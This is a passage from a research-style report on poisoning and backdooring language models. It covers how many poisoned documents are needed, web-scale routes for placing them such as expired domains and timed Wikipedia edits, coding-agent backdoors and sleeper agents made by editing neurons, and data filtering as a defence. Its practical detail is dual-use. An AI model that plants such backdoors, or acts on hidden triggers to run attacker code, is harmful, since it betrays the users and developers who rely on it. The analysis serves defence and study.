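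Untriggered poison has no such protection, which is why ordinary instructions cancelled the bad financial advice only when it had no trigger.

The attacker also benefits from large gradients, because at first the model predicts a sudden switch to gibberish or German very badly.

The model must still take enough gradient steps on poisoned documents to learn the rule, and the clean steps in between must not erase it. The first condition depends on the count, perhaps through the number of separate steps, as the Pythia experiments suggested. The second depends on the amount of clean data, so corpus size could matter again.

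This is reasoning, not an experimental result, but it leads to a prediction. Suppose the trigger occurs naturally once in every 10 billion tokens, always followed by normal text. A corpus of 260 billion tokens would contain about 26 clean occurrences, so 250 poisoned documents would make up 91% of the evidence about the trigger. A corpus of 33 trillion tokens would contain 3,300 clean occurrences, and the same 250 documents would make up 7%. For a trigger like this, the count needed should grow in proportion to the corpus once the natural occurrences outnumber the planted ones. The fixed-count experiments did not vary how often the trigger occurs in clean data, so the prediction is untested.

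### Results for simpler models

The argument has an exact counterpart for linear classifiers, which label an input $x$ by the sign of a weighted sum $f \cdot x$. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold et al., 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in such a classifier, and extends the proof to simple neural networks.

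The proof compares how hard the clean and poisoned examples push on the weights. The poisoned example has length $r$ and points in a random direction. There are $n$ clean examples of length at most $R$, and $\tau$ measures how much any of them overlaps with that direction (0 for none, 1 for complete). The constant $C$ sets how much the training procedure cares about fitting examples. While the classifier still gets the poisoned example wrong, that example contributes $Cr^2$ to its own score, and each clean example can subtract at most $C\tau R r$. The attack is certain to succeed if

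$$C r^2 - C n \tau R\, r > 1$$

If the clean data has no component along the poisoned direction, then $\tau = 0$ and the condition is $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, which doesn't depend on $n$. This is a simple version of the rare-trigger argument. If the clean data overlaps with that direction even slightly, the required strength eventually grows in proportion to $n$.

An attacker who writes text can't do much to increase the strength of an example, since a word is either there or not. The natural alternative is to add copies. With $k$ copies of the same example at a fixed strength, the inequality becomes

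$$k > \frac{1}{C r^2} + \frac{n \tau R}{r}$$

The first term is a fixed count and the second is a fixed fraction of the clean data. Which one dominates depends on the overlap and the size of the dataset. The bound is a worst case because it assumes every clean example opposes the backdoor as strongly as possible. In tests on image, text and tabular data, Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% attack success with far weaker poison than their bounds require. They did not study whether a filter would notice such an unusual example.

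Most earlier theory used fractions, and it is instructive to see why. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) bounds a poisoned model's error on triggered inputs by, roughly, its average error divided by the poison fraction. The bound allows for the possibility that all of the model's mistakes fall on the poisoned part of the data. With $k$ poisoned examples among $n$, and an average error $e$, this gives

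$$\text{error on triggered inputs} \lesssim \frac{e}{k/n} = \frac{e\,n}{k}$$

For many simple statistical models, though, $e$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Then $n$ cancels, and the bound depends only on the count. If the error shrinks more slowly, as $n^{-0.35}$ for example, the count has to grow as $n^{0.65}$. The Chinchilla fit gives an exponent of about 0.35 for language models, but in the experiments the threshold grew more slowly than $n^{0.30}$ in pretraining and $n^{0.13}$ in fine-tuning. The comparison is loose, since prediction loss is not the same as an error rate, but language models evidently learn triggered behaviours much faster than in this worst case.

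#### Networks that learn their own features

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, try to explain the near-constant count directly. They solve a model in which one artificial neuron separates two classes of data. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a fraction $\pi$ of one class and changes the labels of those examples.

If the model can only take weighted sums of fixed features, its learned response to the trigger is proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input then excites that response with strength $\alpha$, so the total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. If the neuron can also learn a direction and square its response along it, training turns that direction towards the trigger. The learned response then grows as $\pi\alpha^2$, the triggered input excites it by $\alpha^2$, and the effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To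 keep the effect constant, the attacker therefore needs

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{(fixed features)} \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{(learned features)}$$

When the fraction of poisoned examples falls a hundredfold, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger in the first case and about 3.2 times stronger in the second. Experiments on image datasets closely matched both relationships. On handwritten digits with 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it.

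Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the constant count, but it explains only why dilution hinders an attacker less than linear models suggest. If the trigger's strength is fixed, $\pi\alpha^4$ is constant only when $\pi$ is constant, which is a fraction rule. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every corpus size and did not need a stronger one when the fraction fell by a factor of 22. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it has no term for the number of examples. Its tests used fractions of 1% to 36%, compared with 0.00016% in Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run. Seddik and Seddik leave training on finite samples to future work.

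Even in theories of this kind, a higher fraction of poison doesn't always help the attacker. In the model in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), more poison strengthens the classifier's response to a weak trigger but can weaken its response to a strong one.

### Evidence that clean text does dilute

Research on memorisation has produced the clearest evidence against a pure count rule. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, randomly choosing whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and tested how well the models had memorised these texts.

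Given the same number of copies of a text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion, on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend larger corpora to protect sensitive data. In the poisoning experiments, by contrast, the count mattered more than the fraction.

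The two results are less contradictory than they look. If the fraction alone determined what a model memorises, a text would need five times as many copies in the larger corpus to be memorised. The reported finding is only that memorisation rises more slowly with the number of copies in that corpus, which is consistent with any increase in the number needed between none and fivefold.

The tasks also differ in two ways that probably matter. The opening of an inserted biography looks like thousands of other biographies, so clean text keeps adjusting the parameters that store it. Each inserted text also has its own details to memorise, while 250 poisoned documents are all examples of the same rule in different words. Another Hubble result suggests that variety helps. Replacing exact copies of the biographies with paraphrases made the 8-billion-parameter model better at recalling details from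 a person's name alone, at least when the biography appeared many times.

Research on memorisation also gives a reason to expect thresholds. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that memorisation rises faster than proportionally with the number of copies and that models seldom memorise text that is rarely repeated. A backdoor that fails with 100 documents and works with 250 would fit this pattern.

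*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tested backdoors in models that learn to match images with captions, and clean data diluted the attack only when the number of poisoned examples was near the threshold. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked equally well on datasets from 50,000 to 3 million examples. With 75, it weakened only at 2 and 3 million. An attacker who used many more poisoned examples than needed would therefore see no effect from added clean data, and neither would an experimenter who tested only large doses.

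### Forgetting against faster learning

A simple calculation connects these findings. Suppose each poisoned document strengthens the backdoor by an amount $a$, and the model forgets exponentially, with a memory that lasts for about $M$ tokens of clean text. If $k$ poisoned documents are spread evenly through a corpus of $D$ tokens, the backdoor's strength at the end of training is

$$W = a\,k\,\frac{M}{D}\left(1 - e^{-D/M}\right)$$

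When the corpus is much shorter than the model's memory, this is close to $ak$, so only the count matters. As the corpus grows much longer than the memory, it approaches $aM \cdot k/D$, and only the fraction matters. The change is gradual. The attacker needs 5% more documents than with a very small corpus when $D$ is a tenth of $M$, 58% more when they are equal, and ten times as many when $D$ is ten times $M$.

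Forgetting is probably slower than exponential, since the backdoor in Pythia faded only with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. If the surviving part of the backdoor instead shrinks as $t^{-\delta}$, where $t$ is the amount of clean text that follows and $\delta$ is small, the same calculation gives a threshold count that grows as $D^{\delta}$. The exponent $\gamma$ from the pretraining experiments would then be a measure of forgetting. A $\gamma$ of 0.3, the upper limit from the Chinchilla-trained models, would mean that ten times as much clean text halves what is left of the backdoor.

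Models do forget training texts over long stretches of further training. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues inserted texts during only one part of a 100-billion-token run. A 1-billion-parameter model that trained on them in the first quarter no longer showed memorization of them at the end, after another 75 billion tokens. Texts inserted in the last quarter left a stronger trace than texts spread through the whole run. The clean training after the Pythia poisoning covered about 6 billion tokens at most, so those tests could have missed most of the forgetting.

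Increasing model size had the opposite effect. In the same study, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model when both were trained on the same 500 billion tokens. This could have offset dilution in the Chinchilla-trained models.

In the calculation above, if $a$ grows with model size as $N^{\eta}$ and the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the threshold count scales as $D^{\delta-\eta}$. The count stays constant if the two exponents happen to be equal, and falls with scale if $\eta > \delta$, meaning that larger models gain efficiency faster than they lose it to forgetting.

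At least in pretraining, the near-constant count seems to come from two effects that happen to cancel rather than from a law, since nothing requires their exponents to match. Such canceling can't explain the language-switching runs on GPT-3.5, where the model stayed the same and the threshold still barely moved. The more likely explanation there is that the model forgot very little over the short stretches of clean data between poisoned examples.

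### Formulas fitted to the experiments

The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama fine-tuning runs gives the attack success rate for $b$ poisoned examples among $n$:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{b}}$$

Setting the left side to 0.70, for a 70% success rate, and taking logarithms gives $0.86^{b} \ln n = \ln(0.86/0.70) \approx 0.206$. With 1,000 examples, $\ln n$ is 6.9, so $0.86^b$ has to fall to 0.030, which takes about 23 poisoned examples. With 100,000 examples, $\ln n$ is 11.5 and the count rises to about 27, so a hundred times as much data requires about four more poisoned examples.

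The general solution for a success rate $s$ is

$$b = \frac{\ln \ln n - \ln \ln (0.86/s)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

Because of the double logarithm, squaring the size of the dataset adds only 4.6 poisoned examples, whether it grows from a thousand examples to a million or from a million to a trillion.

One way to read the formula is that the poison has to close a gap. Without poison, the success rate is about one in $n$, which is $\ln n$ below the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. Each poisoned example removes 14% of the remaining gap. More clean data only widens the initial gap, and only logarithmically.

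This formula is not an established law, since other formulas fit about as well. Souly and colleagues note that small changes to the data can produce a different equation. They also looked for the simplest formula that contained all the variables, so $n$ appears partly because the search required it. A count growing as $n^{0.03}$ would fit the two answers above equally well. At a billion examples, the fitted formula gives 31 and the power law gives 35, a difference too small for any of these experiments to detect.

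The formula's ceiling of 86% is also too low, since one of the Llama models complied with 96% of triggered requests.

For Pythia, the fit was $(4.7 \times 10^{-3})^{0.37^{b}}$, which does not include $n$. It reaches 80% when $b$ is about three, so $b$ evidently counts something like full batches of a thousand passages rather than single examples. Those runs all had the same length, so the absence of $n$ is weaker evidence than it seems.

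### Damage to overall quality

When poison makes a model worse in general, the harm depends on the fraction of poisoned text, because the model can't fit both the clean and the poisoned text and learns a compromise that reflects their proportions. Halder and colleagues work out how the damage should grow with the poison fraction $\varepsilon$.

Their starting point is a model whose loss changes smoothly with its parameters. Training on the mixture minimises

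$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

Without poison, the best parameters are at a minimum of the clean loss. Poisoning a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data moves them by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near the minimum, the clean loss rises with the square of this distance, so the damage grows as $\varepsilon^2$, and cutting the fraction to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. For example, if the clean loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and the poison loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, the minimum of the mixture is at $\theta = \varepsilon$, where the clean loss is $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$.

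Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth model of this kind allows only whole-number powers of $\varepsilon$. But when they pretrained language models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the fitted powers were not whole numbers. The poisoned examples contained gibberish or a switch to French after a trigger.

Heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the signal, could explain the fractional powers. In Halder and colleagues' simplified model, the chance that an example is larger than $t$ falls as $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ makes extreme examples more common. The learner clips everything above a level $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ preserves more of the signal from rare examples but lets each poisoned example do more harm, so the best $\tau$ depends on the amount of poison.

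The result depends on how much clean data there is for each direction in which the model can change.

- If the number of directions grows in step with the data, each direction gets only a few clean examples. A poisoned example hits few directions, but where it hits, nothing outweighs it, and it causes an error of about $\tau^2$. The total damage is roughly $\tau^{-q} + \varepsilon\tau^2$, and the best choice of $\tau$ gives $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.
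- If clean data is plentiful in every direction, each direction gets a diluted share of the poison, which shifts it by about $\varepsilon\tau$. The damage is roughly $(\tau^{-(q-1)} + \varepsilon\tau)^2$, and the best choice gives $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.

The practical difference is large. The table shows how much the damage shrinks when the poison fraction falls by a factor of 100.

| Tail exponent $q$ | Few clean examples per direction | Plentiful clean data |
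|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 times less | 22 times less |
| 2 | 10 times less | 100 times less |
| 4 | 22 times less | 1,000 times less |
| Smooth model, for comparison | – | 10,000 times less |

Diluting the poison therefore always helps, but with heavy tails it can help far less than it would under the smooth model. The first case also resembles the rare-trigger argument, because a poisoned example has its full effect wherever clean data is scarce.

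Real training runs don't fit either case neatly. Halder and colleagues attribute part of the drift in the fitted power to finite runs not stopping exactly where the loss on new clean text is lowest. Away from that point, a small shift does damage in proportion to $\varepsilon$ itself, so the power starts near 1. In their account, it then falls for smaller models and rises for larger ones as training continues.

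To apply the theory to language models, Halder and colleagues treat training time as the clipping level, because longer training picks up rarer signals but also gives the poison more time to act. They call this a modelling hypothesis. They found the heavy-tailed structure it needs in a model with 168 million parameters, but several of its other assumptions are untested.

### Predicting the threshold for a new behaviour

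None of these theories predicts how many examples are needed to plant an untested behaviour. The thresholds in fine-tuning range from about 15 examples for changing a one-word label to the 750 or more that Pallakonda and colleagues needed for an extra command, and every theory takes this difference as given. The 0.86 in the Llama formula comes from fitting it to the attack's results. The proof for linear classifiers depends on lengths and overlaps, which have no agreed equivalent for a phrase in a document. Harder behaviours seem to need more examples, but no accepted measure of hardness ranks them in advance.

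The theories also don't account for the learning rate, which moved the language-switching threshold from 90 examples to 20, or explain why runs that differ only in their random seed can succeed or fail near the threshold. They don't cover post-training, so they can't predict how many documents a backdoor needs to survive until release.

The effect of corpus size may be easier to predict than the threshold itself. Researchers could measure how quickly one model forgets a planted association over tens of billions of clean tokens, and how much faster a larger model learns it. These measurements would give $\delta$ and $\eta$, which could be used to estimate how the count should change in a corpus too large for experiments.

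## Evidence from the open web and from real poisoning attempts

In the pretraining experiments, the researchers added the poison to the corpus themselves. An outsider would have to publish documents and hope that a developer collected them. Hu and colleagues assume that this works, and that the attacker can supply up to 0.1% of the corpus without knowing how the developer trains the model. Anyone can publish a web page, but that doesn't establish how many poisoned documents would end up in a corpus, or whether anyone has tried to put them there.

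### How much an outsider could place

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a very large literature assumed that attackers had access to training data. They looked for ways to get that access and found two weaknesses in how people assemble web datasets.

The first concerns large image collections. Their makers often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, because the images take up too much storage or raise copyright problems. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who registers one controls what new users download from it. Most of the lists gave users no way to check that an image was unchanged.

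Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they priced. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M. They also registered some expired domain names and answered every request with an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To see what such access could do, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions unchanged. The resulting model put a chosen image in the wrong category 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time.

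The other weakness affects text datasets that use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it a few minutes later. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of edit records that a well-timed attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

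The estimate counts articles, not tokens, and assumes one malicious edit to every article in the encyclopedia. Carlini and colleagues say that limits on editing speed and account bans would probably keep a real attacker well below it. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

### Comparison with 250 documents

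English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles in 2022, so 6.5% is roughly 420,000.

| Source | Estimated reach of an outsider | Multiple of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, for $60 a year | 41,000 images | about 160 |
| COYO-700M, for $60 a year | 75,000 images | about 300 |
| English Wikipedia, one snapshot | 420,000 articles | about 1,700 |

The image rows are there only for scale, since the 250-document result comes from text.

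How alarming the Wikipedia figure is depends on whether an attack needs a fixed fraction of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile, an open text corpus, so 6.5% of its articles would be about 0.1% of that corpus, the fraction poisoned in most of the pretraining runs by Zhang and colleagues. But corpora have grown much faster than Wikipedia. If each of the 420,000 articles carried 1,680 poisoned tokens, those tokens would make up 0.005% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about a twentieth as much. An attacker could no longer poison 0.1% of such a corpus through Wikipedia alone, but could still use it to insert 250 poisoned documents.

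If about 6.5% of malicious edits reach the snapshot, as the same estimate suggests, an attacker would need to make around 3,800 edits to get 250 of them in. That is a tiny number compared with Wikipedia's size, but administrators would probably notice such a burst of vandalism.

An attacker could avoid the editors by publishing on their own website. Carlini and colleagues note that broad web crawls have no trusted copy to compare against and no curator who could spot malicious changes. Developers still filter out much of the crawled text. The 2023 estimates cover only what enters the download or snapshot, so they don't give the share of newly published pages that survive this filtering.

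The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the behaviour. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, states that 250 documents are enough for backdoors in general, but the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues worked well only at the highest number they tried, about 500,000 short documents, which is more than the whole Wikipedia estimate.

### What the maintainers changed

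Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of the affected datasets before publishing. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if the file changes at all. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem. Carlini's team suggested randomising the order of the snapshot or holding it back while moderators catch up, but reported no change to the snapshots.

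Hashes fix the lapsed-website problem, but checking them also discards many images that are probably harmless. Of the 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatched images had presumably been resized or re-encoded. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. A hash can only show that a page hasn't changed since someone indexed it, so it can't detect a page that was malicious from the start.

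### Searching for an attack that had already happened

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched for one because the lapsed-website weakness had existed for years and was easy to exploit. They looked for websites whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset came out.

In one collection of 3.3 million images, only one website fitted the pattern of a possible poisoning attempt. Its new owner, a domain-name speculator, returned an advertisement to every request. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million images had changed in some way, but a check of a sample of a few thousand websites found nothing malicious.

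This is decent evidence that nobody had used this method on these two datasets by 2022. We can infer little from it about text, where an attacker can poison a page without buying anything, so there is no change of ownership to look for.

### Text published for chatbots to find

Many chatbots now search the web while answering, so a false page can reach a user by two routes, which news reports often fail to distinguish. In poisoned training, the page changes the model's parameters, and the effect remains after the page is gone. In live reading, the chatbot finds the page through search and copies its claim into the answer. This leaves the parameters unchanged, and the chatbot stops repeating the claim once the page disappears or the user turns search off.

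Thresholds like 250 documents don't apply when a model reads web pages while answering, because one page can be enough if it ranks highly for the user's question. Someone who wants to spread a claim about this week's news can also do it much faster this way than by waiting for the next model.

The best-known campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that publishes articles in enormous numbers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time, and that seven of them cited its articles as sources. A chatbot that cites a page has usually just read it, so the audit is fairly good evidence of contaminated search results, but not of a changed model. Showing that a model had changed would require asking the same questions with search turned off and, ideally, comparing models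 trained before and after the network began publishing. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread, so that figure doesn't measure the error rate for ordinary questions.

Other people are targeting training itself. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement that wants to make future models unreliable by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. The article shows intent and some activity, but it doesn't show that any model was affected.

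The movement also aims to damage models' overall quality, the goal for which the count rule helps an attacker least, because clean text dilutes that damage. A few hundred corrupted pages would have little effect in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### Datasets and model files on public repositories

Attackers can reach fine-tuning data more directly, because developers often download ready-made datasets and models from sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload them. The poison does not have to get through a web crawl, and it can make up a far larger share of the victim's training data.

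In *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, an anonymous writer claims to have published a dataset with backdoored examples in October 2025 and to have counted 2,400 downloads by March 2026. The site removed the dataset within 48 hours after the writer reported it in April. Nobody has confirmed the account, and it documents at most an attempt, because the writer doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the data. The downloads are weak evidence of training, since one person or an automated tool can account for many of them.

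Security companies publish firmer numbers, but mostly about ordinary malware in model files. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security firm JFrog of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face. This code attacks the computer that opens the files, and the model hasn't learned anything from it. These are real attacks on people who use AI models, and they show that attackers use the repositories, but they provide no evidence about poisoned training.

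Microsoft published two pieces of research on related risks in November 2026. One of them, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. This attack is the supply-chain version of the agent backdoors from the fine-tuning experiments, and the paper is best read as an account of what can happen.

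Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent without any training data, by directly editing fewer than ten of the model's neurons. They also found that frontier AI agents could spot the unusual edits. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company has not seen anyone use the technique in the wild. Neither the number nor the fraction of poisoned examples matters to an attacker who can edit a model's weights this way.

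### Demonstrations on open-weight models

The clearest cases of changed models come from researchers who changed their own copies. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a security researcher poisoned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. According to *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), a summary on the threat-monitoring site ThreatCluster, she used ten malicious training examples, and the model ended up running code from outside.

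Ten is far fewer than the 750 or more that Pallakonda and colleagues needed for an extra command, but the figure of ten is second-hand. The low cost is easier to believe, because the fine-tuning runs in other experiments were short.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar demonstration by one person at a security company, who backdoored several open-weight models using a single graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours of training per model. When asked to modify the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models included the malicious addition in every output, but they behaved normally on every other task tested. A user's own request can set off the backdoor, as with the ordinary-text trigger of Hu and colleagues.

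*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, flyingpenguin's reply to Semgrep, objects that both demonstrations leave out the hard part of a real attack, which is getting other people to use the altered model. A malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so anyone who sticks to the developer's official release is unaffected. That seems right for these two cases, but sticking to the official release does not help if it was itself trained on poisoned data, as in the pretraining experiments.

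| Case | Changed a model? | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues' replaced images | Yes, in the laboratory | Controlled experiment |
| Pravda network | Not shown | Audit of chatbots, several of which cited its pages |
| Anti-AI publishing | Not shown | News report of intent |
| Uploaded Hugging Face dataset | Unknown | Anonymous, unconfirmed account |
| 400 malicious model files | No learned behaviour | Security firm's count |
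| Microsoft's edited neurons | Yes, by direct editing | The company's own research |
| Paxton-Fear's model | Yes, her own copy | News reports of a demonstration |
| AISLE's models | Yes, the researcher's own copies | First-hand account of a demonstration |

None of these cases shows a stranger's documents changing a model that a developer then released.

### How much the lack of known cases is worth

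A lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a backdoor has little visible effect without its trigger and people usually wouldn't notice it. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. A successful attacker would also have good reason to keep quiet.

Suppose, for illustration, that each successful backdoor has a 10% chance of eventually being discovered. If you had thought there was a 20% chance that a particular released model contained one, the lack of a discovery should lower that only to about 18%. Finding none in any released model is better evidence against poisoning on a large scale. If released models contained fifty independent backdoors, the chance that nobody would have found any is about one in 200, compared with 59% if they contained five.

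The discovery rate is a guess, and it surely differs between kinds of poison. Users would probably notice a model that had become worse at everything, but a planted belief with no trigger is harder to recognise because it looks like any other mistake the model might have picked up from the web.

A strange response to a strange phrase wouldn't prove that a model had been poisoned, since language models sometimes behave oddly on rare text anyway. To document a real case, an investigator would need the planted documents, proof that they were in the training data, and a model that responds to the trigger. Outsiders who already know the trigger can test it on any public model. But usually only the developer can check whether the documents were in the training data, which developers rarely publish.

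## What a fixed count means for filtering data and checking models

If a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned documents, the useful measure of a filter is how many of them get past it. Suppose the filter catches a share $r$ and the attacker needs $k$ documents to survive. On average, the attacker has to plant

$$\frac{k}{1-r}$$

documents. For 250 survivors, a filter that catches 90% of the poison raises the requirement to 2,500, one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000, and one that catches 99.9% raises it to 250,000.

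If the fraction decided the outcome, the 99% filter would still multiply the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs by 100, but the starting number would be higher. In a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, the fraction that worked in the largest model Souly and colleagues trained comes to about 32,000 documents, which the filter would raise to 3.2 million. With a fixed count, the filter raises the requirement from 250 documents to 25,000, whatever the size of the corpus.

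A filter can miss some poisoned documents and still stop an attack. The gibberish backdoor failed in every run with 100 poisoned documents, so catching 60% of 250 would probably have stopped it. The filter can miss more when the behaviour is harder to plant. The command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues worked well at about 500,000 short documents, and if a filter caught 90%, an attacker would have to plant about 5 million to get that many through.

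The formula treats $r$ as a fixed property of the filter, which is optimistic. One attacker's documents tend to resemble one another, so a filter that misses one will probably miss many. A 99% detection rate, averaged over many attacks, could mean that the filter catches every document from 99 attackers and none from the hundredth, who still needs only 250 documents.

### False alarms when poison is rare

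Take 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, which is the amount of text in the largest run by Souly and colleagues, and suppose that 250 of them are poisoned. A filter with 99% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate leaves two or three poisoned documents and discards about 2.6 million clean ones. If there are $P$ poisoned and $C$ clean documents and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

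$$\frac{rP}{rP + fC} = \frac{247.5}{247.5 + 2{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.0095\%$$

or about one in 10,000.

A developer can tolerate losing 1% of the text, since ordinary cleaning of web data removes far more. The false alarms are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether an attack took place. Reading 2.6 million flagged documents at one a minute would take more than 20 years of full-time work. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

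Fine-tuning data is much easier to investigate. In a set of 10,000 examples with 90 poisoned ones, the same filter flags about 89 poisoned examples and 99 clean ones. Nearly half the flags are correct, and one person could read all of them in a day.

Evaluations of defences often omit the false-alarm rate needed for this calculation. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveys 21 published evaluations of filters for a related problem, poisoned documents that a chatbot retrieves while answering. Twelve of them give no false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence would use.

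### What changes the number of survivors

Adding clean documents leaves the number of poisoned ones unchanged but increases the number of clean ones the filter wrongly flags. At 33 trillion tokens, the 1% false-alarm rate would discard 330 million clean documents, and about one in 1.3 million flagged documents would be poisoned. Clean data helps against a triggered backdoor when it contains the trigger or contradicts the planted behaviour, but a developer who doesn't know the backdoor can't easily supply such data.

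Random subsampling reduces the number of poisoned documents, but it is a poor filter because it removes poisoned and clean documents at the same rate. Keeping a random 40% of the corpus would leave about 100 of 250 poisoned documents and discard 60% of the clean text. An attacker who had planted 625 would still have about 250 left.

Deduplication works against copies but removes few documents that differ from one another. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on pages that opponents of AI serve to web crawlers. Some come from "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and some from a service that supplies deliberately wrong text and code. Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to build many training corpora, captured pages from three such sources 704 times in the first half of 2026. Deduplication cut one source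 from 179 captures to 55 documents, but removed only 16 of the 525 captures from the other two, whose pages were nearly all different. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments also differed from one another.

A limit on documents per source forces an attacker to use more sites. If a developer accepts at most 10 documents from any site, getting 250 poisoned documents into the training data takes at least 25 sites, or 2,500 if a filter then removes 99% of the poisoned documents. The limit is hard to apply to sites where many people write, such as Wikipedia or a code repository, because enforcing it would discard some of the best text, while an exemption would let an attacker place many documents on one site.

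Provenance records note where and when each document was collected. They don't lower the number of poisoned documents on their own, but they let a developer act on outside information. For example, members of Reddit communities had publicly disclosed all three sources whose pages reached Common Crawl, so a developer could have excluded those sources by address without evaluating the pages. If someone finds a poisoned document after training, a developer can also use the records to find what else came from the same place.

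### Tests of ordinary data cleaning

Developers already run web text through a series of automatic filters that remove spam, near-duplicates, unwanted languages and pages with little real content. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether this cleaning also removes poison. They rebuilt four published pipelines, three for text and one for code, and fed in 1,971 outputs from Poison Fountain, the service that supplies wrong text and code. Three people checked a sample of 322 outputs and found fabricated facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68%.

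The table compares this material with ordinary raw data from the web or code repositories. The last column applies the survival rate to the 250-document threshold.

| Pipeline | Material | Poison Fountain output kept | Ordinary raw data kept | Documents needed for 250 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Text | 13.0% | 8.7% | about 1,900 |
| C4 | Text | 50.8% | 15.3% | about 490 |
| DCLM | Text | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 250,000 |
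| StarCoder2 | Code | 93.6% | 95.0% | about 270 |

The pipelines don't separate this material from real data. Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb and C4 at a higher rate than the raw crawl did, partly because only 28.1% of the crawl was in English. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, the absolute survival rate matters too. Nothing in DCLM detects errors, but it keeps so few documents of any kind that an attacker would need around 250,000 of these to get enough through.

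That protection is accidental, because most removals came from a rule that tends to reject technical documentation, the style of much of Poison Fountain's text. The rule removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. The code pipeline provided almost no protection. Among the code documents that people had checked, 66.5% were defective before cleaning, and 65.2% of those that remained were defective after it.

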